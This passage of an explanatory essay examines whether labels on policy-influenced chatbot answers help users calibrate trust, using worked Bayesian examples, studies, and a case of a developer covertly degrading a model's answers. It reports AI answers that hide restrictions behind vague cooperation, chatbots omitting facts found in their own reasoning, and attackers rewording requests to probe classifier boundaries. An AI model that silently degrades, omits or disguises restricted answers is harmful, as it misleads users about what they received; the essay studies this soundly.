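# Do labels on policy-influenced AI answers help users calibrate their trust?

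## What a policy-influenced answer is, and what calibrated trust means

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek write their answers with large language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of text. The answers depend on rules as well as on this training. The company that trains the model (the *developer*) sets some of the rules, the business that builds a product on it (the *deployer*) adds others, and advertisers and governments may impose their own. A *policy-influenced answer* is an answer whose content such a rule has changed. A *policy label* is a notice telling the user that such a rule affected this answer or this system.

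Labels are supposed to help people give an answer the weight it deserves. Whether they can depends first on how the policy affected the answer, which varies considerably between policies.

### One question, five answers

Suppose a chemical plant has leaked solvent into a river, and someone living downstream asks an assistant whether the tap water is safe and how much of the solvent would be dangerous. A full answer would give the legal limit, describe the symptoms of exposure and say where to find the latest test results.

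The assistant may refuse to answer, for example by saying only that it cannot discuss an industrial accident in a country whose government treats such accidents as a sensitive subject. The user gets no answer but at least knows that it is missing. Refusals, whoever orders them, extend well beyond dangerous material. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) recorded them on historical events and biographies of public figures.

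The model may also answer only in part, typically because the developer has a rule against giving out toxic doses. The user then gets sound paragraphs about solvents but no toxic dose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between answering directly, refusing and suggesting alternatives, and giving a "safe-completion", which stays general and leaves out operational detail. In training, the model's reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so an unsafe answer gets no reward, however useful it is. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a less transparent variant, an answer that looks cooperative but is deliberately vague and contains no words of refusal. The study's 480 participants liked this better than any other way of declining, and it cut negative perceptions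 by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But users may not recognise that such an answer has been restricted.

A hedge can also come from a rule. A health insurer that offers the assistant to its customers might instruct it to express doubt about every medical statement. The user then reads that the water "may or may not" be harmful, even though the model has good reason to give a definite answer, and can't tell real doubt from doubt the insurer required. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rulebook for its models, gives a harmless example. When someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the assistant should reply that some people believe so and some don't, because a child may be listening, even though the evidence leaves no uncertainty.

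If a seller of water filters runs the chatbot, or pays for a place in its answers, the reply may steer the user toward a filter without mentioning alternatives, such as the free bottled water the town is handing out. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI but gives deployers (whom it calls "developers") a good deal of freedom. In one of its examples, a shop called Acme tells the assistant not to bring up other stores and to redirect questions about them to Acme's products, and the assistant complies. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know of such instructions, and that their goals may differ from those of whoever wrote them. Governments also steer answers, usually toward a view rather than a product.

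Finally, a safety filter may mistake the question about dangerous amounts for a poisoner's request, and the developer's system may then send it to a different, usually weaker, model. This is a *fallback*. The reply looks like any other but is more likely to contain an outdated limit or the wrong units. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes "route receipts", small notices about how the system produced an answer, partly because a fallback answer may deserve less confidence than one from the intended model.

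### Accurate but incomplete

These answers fail the user in different ways. An answer is *accurate* if its sentences are true, and *complete* if it contains what the user needs to decide. The filter seller's reply could pass any fact-check and still be incomplete.

*Controlling information in the age of AI*, a report on Chinese chatbots, describes a starker case. Its investigators asked DeepSeek twice why Zhang Zhan was in prison. Zhang is a Chinese journalist whom courts have repeatedly sentenced for documenting the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan and reporting on human rights violations. The two replies were almost identical. They focused on China's "independent judiciary" and the dangers of disinformation, and neither mentioned Zhang by name. Such omissions don't necessarily mean that the model lacks the information. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's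 written-out reasoning with its final answers on sensitive topics and found that the answers left out factual content included in the reasoning.

Omissions mislead because readers draw conclusions from what an answer leaves out. If someone asks about tap water and the answer doesn't mention free bottled water, they will probably assume there is none. OpenAI counts deliberately withholding information as "lying by omission" if that information would materially change the user's understanding, and prohibits it by default. But OpenAI says the assistant should answer as if it did not know when a direct answer would expose confidential instructions or hazardous information.

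Disbelief is therefore often the wrong response to a policy label. A user who learns that a rule shortened an answer has good reason to look elsewhere for the rest, but no new reason to doubt what remains. Doubt is warranted when the label discloses a fallback to a weaker model, because weaker models make more mistakes. The filter seller's recommendation calls for some doubt and some looking elsewhere. A label disclosing that a policy prescribed a hedge should, if anything, make the user *more* confident in the hedged statement. A notice that reads only "policy affected this answer" leaves the user to guess which of these reactions fits.

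### Calibrated trust

The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on autopilots, ships and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, started from examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, prefer the term "undertrust" to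 "distrust" for chatbots. For an assistant's answers, *calibrated trust* is trust that matches how often answers of that kind are accurate and complete.

Researchers can put a number on the mismatch, at least for accuracy. They sort answers into groups by how confident people feel about them, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of its answers that are correct. The *expected calibration error* is the average of those gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

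ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers. Zero means a perfect match. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found a much larger error in people's confidence in AI answers than in the models' own confidence. On multiple-choice questions, the main cause was that people believed the answers too readily. The models in that experiment are long out of date, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the finding suggests that many users trust AI answers too much before they see any label.

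*Stated trust* is what people report on a questionnaire, and *reliance* is acting on an answer. Lee and See separated trust as an attitude from reliance as a behaviour because other factors, such as time pressure or the effort of using the machine, can intervene between them. The resident by the river may distrust the chatbot but follow its advice anyway because the water office is closed. People's ratings of accuracy and satisfaction can also differ. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people correct answers, plausible false ones and, in most conditions, refusals. Participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones, but were still more satisfied with the false answers than with a refusal.

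*Discrimination* is the user's ability to accept good answers and reject bad ones, as distinct from how much the user trusts answers overall. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for models' own confidence, between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are wrong. Someone who knows that four in five answers are sound, and so gives every answer 80% confidence, is perfectly calibrated on average but cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect judge scores 1, while this person scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

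Low trust in automation does not guarantee that people will notice its failures. In one experiment that Lee and See reviewed, people with a more complacent attitude to automation caught 53.4% of its failures under one condition, while less complacent people caught 18.7%.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 answers are sound and 20 are defective, meaning they are false or leave out something important.

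| | Sound answers accepted (of 80) | Defective answers accepted (of 20) | All answers accepted | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| Label that lowers trust a little, everywhere | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| Label that lowers trust a lot, everywhere | 48 | 12 | 60 | 56 |
| Label that helps the user discriminate | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |

Without a label, the user accepts 90% of both sound and defective answers and decides correctly 74 times out of 100 (72 sound answers accepted, 2 defective ones rejected). With the strong warning, the user rejects 6 more defective answers but also 24 more sound ones. With the mild warning, the user accepts 80 answers, the same as the number of sound ones, so average trust matches quality exactly. But the user makes six more mistakes than without a label, because the warning doesn't help them choose which answers to reject.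 They still accept 80% of the defective answers, which is far too many. A researcher who measured only average trust would miss these mistakes and judge the label a success.

In general, if a user accepts a share *a* of answers regardless of quality, and a share *g* of the answers is sound, the share of right decisions is *ag* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*), which equals (1 − *g*) + *a*(2*g* − 1). When more than half the answers are sound, any uniform cut in trust lowers this share. Blanket suspicion helps when most answers are bad, or when accepting a bad answer does enough harm compared with rejecting a good one. At the proportions in the table, it would have to do more than four times as much harm, which could well be true for drinking water. Even then, the user is more cautious but no better at telling good answers from bad ones.

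Some real users do react this way. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people about their experience with ChatGPT's errors and showed them an example of one. One participant wrote afterwards that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Others were more careful, with 11% reporting that they consciously adapted their trust to the situation, such as their studies, their work or an important decision. This is closer to calibration, but these users adjusted their trust to the stakes rather than to the quality of the answer.

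### Which labels researchers have tested

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested labels on moderated or censored chatbot answers. The evidence comes from other kinds of labels, some much more closely related than others.

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a machine on its *performance* (what it does and how reliably), its *process* (how it works) and its *purpose* (why someone built it). A policy label gives information about process or purpose, because it shows that a rule affected the answer and perhaps whose rule it was. Users still have to infer the performance, which here means how good the answer is.

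The nearest test so far is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), in which 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one side of a political issue on behalf of a campaign. About a third of them saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its persuasive aim. The card was very nearly a policy label on a steered answer. Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among participants who saw no notice, and by 6.3 points among those who saw the card. A label stating only that the content was AI-generated made no meaningful difference. The study measured attitudes, but did not test whether participants kept the chatbot's true claims and dropped its false ones. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, so some of the persuasion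 that the card removed may have been justified.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested notices within the conversation that named the assistant's manipulative tactics and the hidden incentive behind them. Among 488 participants, those who saw the notices moved 78% less toward the assistant's goal. These notices also resemble labels on steered answers, but they make a much more serious accusation than most policy labels would. Every participant received advice from an assistant with a harmful objective, so reducing its influence was clearly good. However, nobody saw the same notices on good advice, so the study did not measure whether they helped people tell good advice from bad.

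Sponsorship notices mark content that has the same motive as the filter seller's answer, and they name who benefits, but they usually appear on an advertisement or a post rather than on a reply to a user's question. Warnings that a chatbot leans politically describe the whole system and don't identify a rule or the answers it changed. The same is true of the banners that *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested with 2,610 people. They were about *sycophancy*, an assistant's habit of agreeing with the user regardless of merit, which developers generally consider a fault rather than a policy.

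Explained refusals are less similar to policy labels than they appear. Nahar and colleagues gave reasons for some of their refusals, but the reason was always that information was missing or contradictory, never that a rule forbade the answer. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" also give users information about the model's knowledge, and therefore its performance. They reflect policy only when a rule caused the hedge. Labels of AI authorship are the least similar, because they identify what produced the text, which chatbot users already know. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of participants in every group, including the one that saw no label, correctly answered that they had been talking to an AI.

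## How much an ideal user should change their mind on seeing a label

The right reaction to a policy label depends on how often policy affects answers, how much worse it makes them and how reliably the label identifies the affected answers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the three. Real users don't know these numbers, but the calculation shows how much a label could help at best and how strongly people can react before their reaction does harm.

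### From label to belief

A label's *hit rate* (*h*) is the share of policy-influenced answers that carry it. Its *false-alarm rate* (*f*) is the share of unaffected answers that carry it by mistake. If policy influences a share *r* of all answers, the chance that a labelled answer really is policy-influenced is the label's *precision*:

precision = *rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers. Policy influenced 100 of them, and 60% of those are right, meaning accurate and complete. Of the other 900, 90% are right. The label correctly marks 80 of the 100 (a hit rate of 80%) and wrongly marks 45 of the 900 (a false-alarm rate of 5%). So 125 answers carry a label, and policy influenced 80 of them, which gives the label a precision of 64%.

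The user, though, wants to know whether the answer is right. If right and wrong policy-influenced answers are equally likely to be labelled, then on average 48 of the 80 correctly labelled answers are right, and so are 40.5 of the 45 false alarms. That makes 88.5 out of 125, or 70.8%. Among the 875 unlabelled answers, 781.5 are right, or 89.3%. A labelled answer is therefore still much more likely to be right than wrong, but an ideal user should lower their trust in it from 87%, the figure for all 1,000 answers, to 70.8%. On seeing no label, they should raise their trust slightly, to 89.3%.

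These figures are for someone with no opinion about the answer. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models readers who see an AI's verdict on whether a news story is true. An ideal reader combines this verdict with their own impression of the story and the judgments of earlier readers. The calculation is simplest in odds. In the example here, 28% of wrong answers carry a label but only 10% of right ones do, so a label multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.36. A toxicologist who was 97% sure of an answer about solvents should still be 92% sure after seeing the label, while someone who was 50% sure should drop to 27%. This assumes that the user's impression and the label are independent evidence. A user who already doubted an answer because it was vague would count the same evidence twice if the vagueness had also triggered the label.

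### Reacting too little and too much

A user may ignore the label or read it as meaning "false". We can compare these two errors by squaring the gap between trust and the share of right answers in each group, weighting it by the group's share of all answers, and adding up the results.

| User | Trust in labelled answers | Trust in unlabelled answers | Weighted squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 70.8% | 89.3% | 0 |
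| Ignores the label | 87% | 87% | 0.0037 |
| Reads the label as "false" | 30% | 89.3% | 0.0208 |

The second error is more than five times as bad as the first, even though this user trusts the unlabelled answers exactly as much as they should. Ignoring a label leaves the user's calibration unchanged, but overreacting can make it worse. If their trust in labelled answers falls below about 53%, they are worse calibrated than they would have been with no label.

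In general, if a share *w* of answers carries the label, the label does more harm than good once the user cuts their trust by more than 1 + 1/√(1 − *w*) times the ideal amount. This factor is close to two when labels are fairly rare. Here the ideal cut is 16 points and the limit is just over 33 points.

The ignoring user's 0.0037 also measures how much they could have learned from the label. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) explain in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that an ideal reasoner's squared change of belief equals, on average, the uncertainty that the evidence removes. Someone who is 87% sure has an uncertainty (variance) of 0.87 × 0.13, or 0.113. So this label, though fairly accurate by most standards, removes only about 3% of the user's uncertainty about whether an answer is right.

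The label can still change what people should do. If accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, users should accept every answer, labelled or not. They should reject labelled answers if accepting a wrong one does more than 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, and unlabelled answers only if it does more than 8.4 times as much. Between those values, they should accept unlabelled answers and reject labelled ones.

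Here the label helps users discriminate between good and bad answers. Someone who rejects the 125 labelled answers will catch about 36 bad ones, compared with about 16 for someone who rejects 125 at random, although both rely on the AI equally often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also scores discrimination separately from how much people rely on AI overall.

### Rare influence, false alarms and missed cases

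In this example, ideal trust in a labelled answer is 90% minus 30 percentage points times the label's precision. Anything that lowers the precision therefore reduces how far trust should fall, so a smaller drop is enough to be an overreaction. The table changes one feature at a time.

| | Precision | Labelled answers right | Unlabelled answers right | Label does harm if trust in labelled answers falls below |
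|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 64% | 70.8% | 89.3% | 53% |
| Perfect label | 100% | 60% | 90% | 32% |
| Policy influences 10 answers, not 100 | 14% | 85.8% | 89.9% | 82% |
| 270 false alarms, not 45 | 23% | 83.1% | 89.1% | 78% |
| Label catches 20 cases, not 80 | 31% | 80.8% | 87.4% | 74% |
| Label on every answer | 10% | 87% | none | 87% |

In the third row the labelling system has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as before, but six out of seven labels are now false alarms. Engineers have long had this problem with warning devices. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, pointed out that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly go off when there is no danger, because collisions are so rare.

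A label carries almost no information when its precision is close to the share of all answers that policy influences. Examples are a disclaimer under every answer and a label that appears on half of the affected answers and half of the unaffected ones. Even a perfect label gives the user no reason to change their trust if the policy does not make answers worse, as with a rule that only sets a polite tone.

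People may overreact to weak labels. Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 people evidence about which of two possibilities was true. The evidence had 16 different strengths, ranging from pointing the right way just over 50% of the time to nearly always. Participants overreacted to evidence that was right less than about 64% of the time and underreacted to stronger evidence. They treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. By the same measure, the label in the original example has a strength of 73%, so people might react slightly too little. With 270 false alarms, its strength drops to 58%, a level at which participants overreacted. However, participants knew how strong each piece of evidence was, while chatbot users don't know how strong a label is.

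False alarms can also lead people to discount good advice. In *Biased Advice*, Robertson found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest may hurt laypeople in most situations where the advice isn't biased. In these situations the conflict exists but didn't affect the advice, so a true disclosure works as a false alarm.

People don't always respond sensibly to alarms, even when they know how often the alarms are false. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant with an alarm for faulty products. The alarm always went off for 80% of faulty products and 40% of good ones, but the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10% to 90% because the researchers varied how common faults were. The students practised with the alarm and then saw its true error rates. For 35 students,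 the alarm was right half the time or less. Sixteen of these ignored more than 90% of alarms, and another 16 responded to some and ignored others, although they had no way of telling which were real. The remaining three obeyed nearly every alarm. Participants in a second experiment could check alarms against other data, and they ignored far fewer. A chatbot user who has the time can similarly check an answer against other sources.

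Missed cases make the absence of a label less informative, because unlabelled answers become harder to distinguish from the average answer. They have less effect on how informative a label is. A developer can reduce misses by labelling answers on weaker evidence, but this produces more false alarms. The hit rate may also be unstable, particularly if the model itself produces the label. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether models disclose that they are AI when users ask. Most of the text models did so almost always by default, but less than half the time after an instruction to play an ordinary human character. Being an AI is much simpler for a model to report than the effect of a policy on an answer.

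Misses may not be random either. Suppose the developer in the original example leaves the label off 20 policy-influenced answers that are all wrong. Labelled answers are then right 80.4% of the time and unlabelled ones 87.9%, so the gap shrinks from 18.5 points to 7.5. An ideal user who suspected this should give the label much less weight.

### Direction and size

So far the user has only had to decide how likely an answer is to be right. But many answers are estimates, and a user who knows in which direction and how far the policy shifts an estimate can correct for it.

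Suppose the water-filter seller's chatbot gives the solvent level in the river as 50 micrograms per litre. A user who knows that it always overstates the level by 20 can subtract 20 and get the true figure, 30. If the label reads only "may be biased", and the user thinks the overstatement is equally likely to be 20 or nothing, the best they can do is subtract 10, which leaves them 10 off either way. If they don't even know the direction, and 20 too high is as likely as 20 too low, they should keep 50 as their estimate but be less sure of it.

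Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, argue that people correct for bias using their own theory of its direction and size, and that this theory may be wrong. In their first experiment, 120 students read a speech in favour of new exams by someone who had either praised or insulted their university. Normally the likeable speaker was more persuasive. When the experimenters asked students not to let their opinion of the speaker influence them, the difference disappeared and reversed slightly. But this request did not make the students better at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

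In a second experiment, some students were thinking carefully about the speech, and the speaker's likeability had not affected their views. When the experimenters asked them to correct for it anyway, they found the disliked speaker *more* persuasive than the liked one. A vague policy label could plausibly create a bias in the same way when the policy had not affected the answer.

Even when people know the direction of a bias, they shouldn't ignore the advice. In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh (2017) had experts recommend one of two actions to decision makers, who could also choose neither. Decision makers partly discounted recommendations for the action that a biased expert favoured, but the recommendations still made them more likely to choose one of the two actions, as economic theory predicts. In *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, Li and Madarasz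 (2008) show that, in theory, adviser and advised can both be better off when the bias stays hidden, because a strongly biased adviser can then communicate more precisely. The filter calculation leaves out this possibility, since it assumes that the seller's chatbot gives the same figure with or without the label.

### What to make of silence

In the original example, an ideal user should trust an answer 2.3 points more when it has no label, because the labelling system catches most cases. The implied truth effect, in which unlabelled items gain credibility when others carry labels, is therefore partly justified. But economists have a well-known argument that when companies choose what to disclose, users should treat silence as bad news.

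In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom separately described what economists call *unravelling*. In a simple example, products have quality grades from 1 to 5, which sellers can prove at no cost. A seller with a 5 will reveal it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has a 4 at most, so a seller with a 4 also gains by revealing it, then one with a 3, and so on. Only the worst sellers stay silent, so buyers should assume that any silent seller has a 1.

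For AI assistants, the argument applies most directly to a certificate that no policy affected an answer. If companies could easily prove this, they would certify the answers that policy hadn't affected, and users should assume that policy had influenced the rest. Companies have an incentive to withhold a policy label, however, because using one means admitting that policy influenced the answer.

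The argument also needs strong assumptions. *Disclosure models* (2025), lecture slides from Duke University, points out that silence does not have to mean the worst if disclosure is costly or the sender may have nothing to disclose. For example, a deployer may not know whether the developer's rules changed a particular answer. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), when disclosure is costly and nobody knows which way a sender leans, neither kind of sender reveals information in a middle range.

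Knowing the direction of the bias makes silence easier to interpret. In the model in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022), an expert whose bias is unknown may be silent because they know nothing, because they want a high estimate and are hiding a low one, or because they want a low estimate and are hiding a high one. If the decision maker knows the expert wants a high estimate, silence suggests that the true value is low. Similarly, if a chatbot leaves out the latest water tests, a user who knows that a filter company runs it has some reason to suspect that the tests were reassuring. A label naming the sponsor would give the user that reason, but one reading "policy affected this answer" would not.

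People don't take this reasoning far enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders could reveal private information to receivers or keep quiet. Senders revealed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, whereas the unravelling argument predicts that all but the worst-placed senders will disclose. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. The senders expected this and were right on average, so they had good reason to hide bad news.

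Receivers stayed too trusting unless they got repeated feedback about what silent senders had hidden. Chatbot users will rarely get this feedback, because they seldom find out later that a rule had changed an unlabelled answer.

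## How assistants mark or hide the influence of policy today

In June 2026, Claude's users learned that a rule could change answers without notice, because the developer had disclosed this in a technical document. The same model put visible notices on other policy-influenced answers.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, with new *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. The same happened with suspected *distillation*, which means using one model's answers to train another. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that these fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in all others Fable 5 performed effectively as well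 as Mythos 5, a restricted version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic left another safeguard out of the announcement and described it only in the model's 319-page system card, a report on its testing and risks. The safeguard covered requests for help building the most advanced language models, such as designing specialised chips or the software for large training runs. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Under that wording, Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and Anthropic would not notify users. Anthropic could change the prompt before it reached the model, use "steering vectors" to shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or alter its behaviour with a small amount of extra training. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic,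 concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic said it did this because it did not want to speed up rival developers who might lack comparable safety measures.

Anthropic promised a notice for all other fallbacks, so users had reason to assume that an answer without a notice was full quality. That assumption was correct for nearly everyone, but it could be badly wrong for someone designing AI chips, who was also the least likely to have seen a warning unless they had read the system card.

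In a post also titled *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) explained what this meant for a small software company that trains its own models. If Claude gives such a company bad advice, the company can't tell whether the model was confused, the problem has no solution, or a hidden rule weakened the answer.

The last explanation is more likely for some users than for others. If the affected organisations sent 1% of all traffic, the safeguard would have applied to 3% of their requests, and if they sent only 0.1%, it would have applied to 30%. If, for illustration, half of the weakened answers are bad, compared with 10% of ordinary ones, the chance that the hidden rule caused a given bad answer is about 0.15% for an average user. For the affected organisations, it is 13% in the first case and 68% in the second. Ready's company could not tell whether it was one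 of them, because Anthropic gave examples of the restricted work but did not clearly define its limits. A hidden rule can therefore lower trust even among people whose answers it never changes.

Many AI researchers objected within hours. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the visible safeguards frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. He objected to making a model less intelligent without telling the user, and asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade these requests too. Others doubted the motive, including Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted in Goldman's (2026) *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Ball called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopoly.

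Late on 10 June, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and adopted Lambert's suggestion. Flagged requests about building advanced models now also went to Opus 4.8, with the switch visible to users. Anthropic revised the system card the next day.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still contains some information about the first version of the safeguard, because the company had studied whether it distressed the model. Early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning, though Anthropic reports that the version it launched did not increase signs of distress. The prototypes' failures suggest that such a safeguard differs from a refusal or an omission because impaired reasoning can put mistakes anywhere in an answer. Users of that first version had no notice to prompt them to doubt the answers they received.

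### What the notice tells users now

In Claude's own apps, a flagged request goes to an Opus model, the user sees a notice that the model has switched, and the answer is labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, lists the same four categories as before: offensive cybersecurity, much of biology, distillation and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced models. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that all fallbacks from Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are visible too. These two models block distillation attempts instead of passing them to another model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, keeps strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Users presumably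 see the same notices.

This label is unusually informative because it identifies a specific answer and a specific cause. It also has an advantage over the imperfect labels in the previous section's worked examples, because it is true even when the classifier wrongly flags a harmless question. The weaker model did write the answer, so users lose some quality to an unnecessary fallback but are not misled about the source.

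Users still have to judge how much worse a fallback answer is likely to be, and this varies. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 solved 80% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Pro and Opus 4.8 solved 69%. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, Opus 4.8 scored only 3.4 points lower than Mythos 5 (59.3 against 62.7). Requests that trigger a fallback may differ from typical test questions, but *Agents' Last Exam* included real fallbacks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives a pass rate of 22.8% for the tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for those that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so some of the gap may come from their difficulty. These figures suggest that a fallback answer deserves only modestly less trust.

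Two features of the system make the notice harder to interpret. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so one flagged message can affect many later answers that would not have triggered a classifier. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a user may see a notice after an innocent question because of a document they have not read closely.

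People who use Claude through another company's product may see less. Businesses connect their software to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, which by default blocks a flagged request and returns a category explaining why. If a business chooses to use a fallback model instead, the data it receives will record the switch. But the business designs the screen, so its customers may never learn about the switch unless it shows them.

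### Why a developer might prefer to hide a safeguard

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that invisible safeguards can be narrower because they are harder to probe than visible ones. According to this argument, an attacker who triggers a notice can reword the request and try again until they know roughly where the classifier draws the line. To make this less useful, the developer has to draw the line well short of the dangerous material, which also catches harmless requests near it. Without a notice, the attacker can't easily tell whether they have got past the safeguard, so the developer can draw the line closer to the dangerous material and affect fewer people.

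*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this margin in more detail. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including many that were very likely harmless, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist reports triggering a downgrade by asking "What is protein?".

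The trade-off is real, but later events suggest that much of it was temporary. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own testing, and the notices stayed visible. By September, Anthropic counted its classifiers for biology, distillation and building advanced models among those with the lowest false-positive rates. It had originally hidden the last of these to avoid false positives. Anthropic's help pages do not give the rates, so the comparison is only with its other classifiers, but it does show that a visible safeguard can become narrower over time.

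Developers can also make probing expensive. Anthropic charges for some requests in those three categories even when it blocks them before the model has written anything, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. These charges add up for an attacker who needs thousands of attempts. Legitimate researchers also pay when the classifiers block their requests by mistake, but they at least know that the requests were blocked.

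Hiding a safeguard is less effective if its targets can measure quality another way. A well-equipped rival could give the same tasks to several models and notice that one does unexpectedly badly on chip design. A small company with a single subscription probably could not, so secrecy may mainly confuse the users whom the developer has least reason to stop.

### Other practices, from adverts to silence

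In September 2025, OpenAI began rerouting sensitive conversations in ChatGPT. If its system detected signs of acute distress, for example, a reasoning model would answer even when the user had chosen a different one. Some users of an older model, GPT-4o, noticed that another model was answering individual messages. OpenAI explained that ChatGPT would say which model was active if users asked. A label given only on request helps only people who already suspect a switch. The rerouting also had a different purpose from Anthropic's fallbacks. OpenAI chose the substitute model because it expected that model to handle distress better, so a user who learned of the switch would have had no reason to trust the answer less.

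Adverts get clearer marking. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test them in ChatGPT for some American users. They would appear below the answer, separate from it and labelled, and OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence the answer. If OpenAI keeps that promise, it is right to label only the advert, because no sponsor has changed the answer. The water-filter seller's chatbot in the first section has no such separation, and a label on a neighbouring advert would not reveal that the answer itself steers users toward a filter.

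Restrictions on political criticism often carry no explanation. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a study by the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The board gave 10 commercial models seven kinds of request for political criticism, such as writing a critical pamphlet or limerick, or giving reasons to join a protest. The requests were in English, came from a user in Australia, and varied in whom they targeted. Overall, the models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in places that permit such criticism, including Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, than in countries that punish it, including Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. Claude, for instance, would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but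 not against the Thai king or China's leader.

A user who asks for only one pamphlet and is refused may wrongly conclude that Claude does not write political pamphlets. To learn that the refusal depended on the target, they would have to repeat the request with other leaders, as the board did.

Even the developers may not know the cause. The board could not establish it, but suggested that the models might have picked up biases from their training data or that companies might have weighed their legal risks. Only the second would be a policy in the sense used here. Research by American academics, published in *Nature* in May 2026 and mentioned in the same story, raises a similar difficulty. ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers linked such differences to training text that governments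 had influenced, but found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to change what chatbots say. Censorship may well have shaped the Chinese answer, but no rule was triggered when the model wrote it, so no system could have attached a label at that moment.

### Who can write the label

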